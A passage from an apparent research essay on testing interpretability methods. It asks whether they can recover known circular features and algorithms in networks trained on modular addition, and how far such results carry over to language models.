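The same scores apply to the hidden layer if we treat the entries of ρ(ab) as functions of the input pair. For modular addition, *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) uses a related measure, the share of the hidden layer's variance that depends only on a + b. This measure weights neurons by their amplitude, so it can change even if the subspace they span does not.

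The test should also include principal component analysis and random subspaces of the same dimension, and measure how well the network performs when only the returned subspace is kept. A method designed to return subspaces may have an advantage. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) proposes one that needs only activations and looks for subspaces in which neighbouring points lie close together.

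One could test whether a method identifies the computation as well as the features by adding networks that use the same frequencies but different algorithms, such as Clock and Pizza. The method should give a different explanation for each algorithm.

### From group tasks to language models

Some language models also have circular features. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites two-dimensional ones for days, months and years. A method that can't recover a known circle from a small network is therefore unlikely to recover these reliably. But a sparse autoencoder that fails on modular addition might still work well on other language model features, because it assumes that each feature is active on few inputs, whereas a frequency in modular addition is active on all of them.

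A method's success on a group task would also be limited evidence that it works on language models. In a group task, the network is small, researchers can test every input, and the right basis is known from mathematics. A language model represents many more features, which may overlap, and usually nobody knows what they should be. Jeong and colleagues found that their projector was no better than a random subspace when the group elements were passed through an ordinary encoder instead of being given to the network as separate symbols.

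A natural intermediate step is to hide a known computation inside a larger task. For example, the transformer of Exoo and colleagues looks up the values of letters before adding those values. Exoo and colleagues knew which waves to look for, so the next test is whether a method can find the waves without that information.
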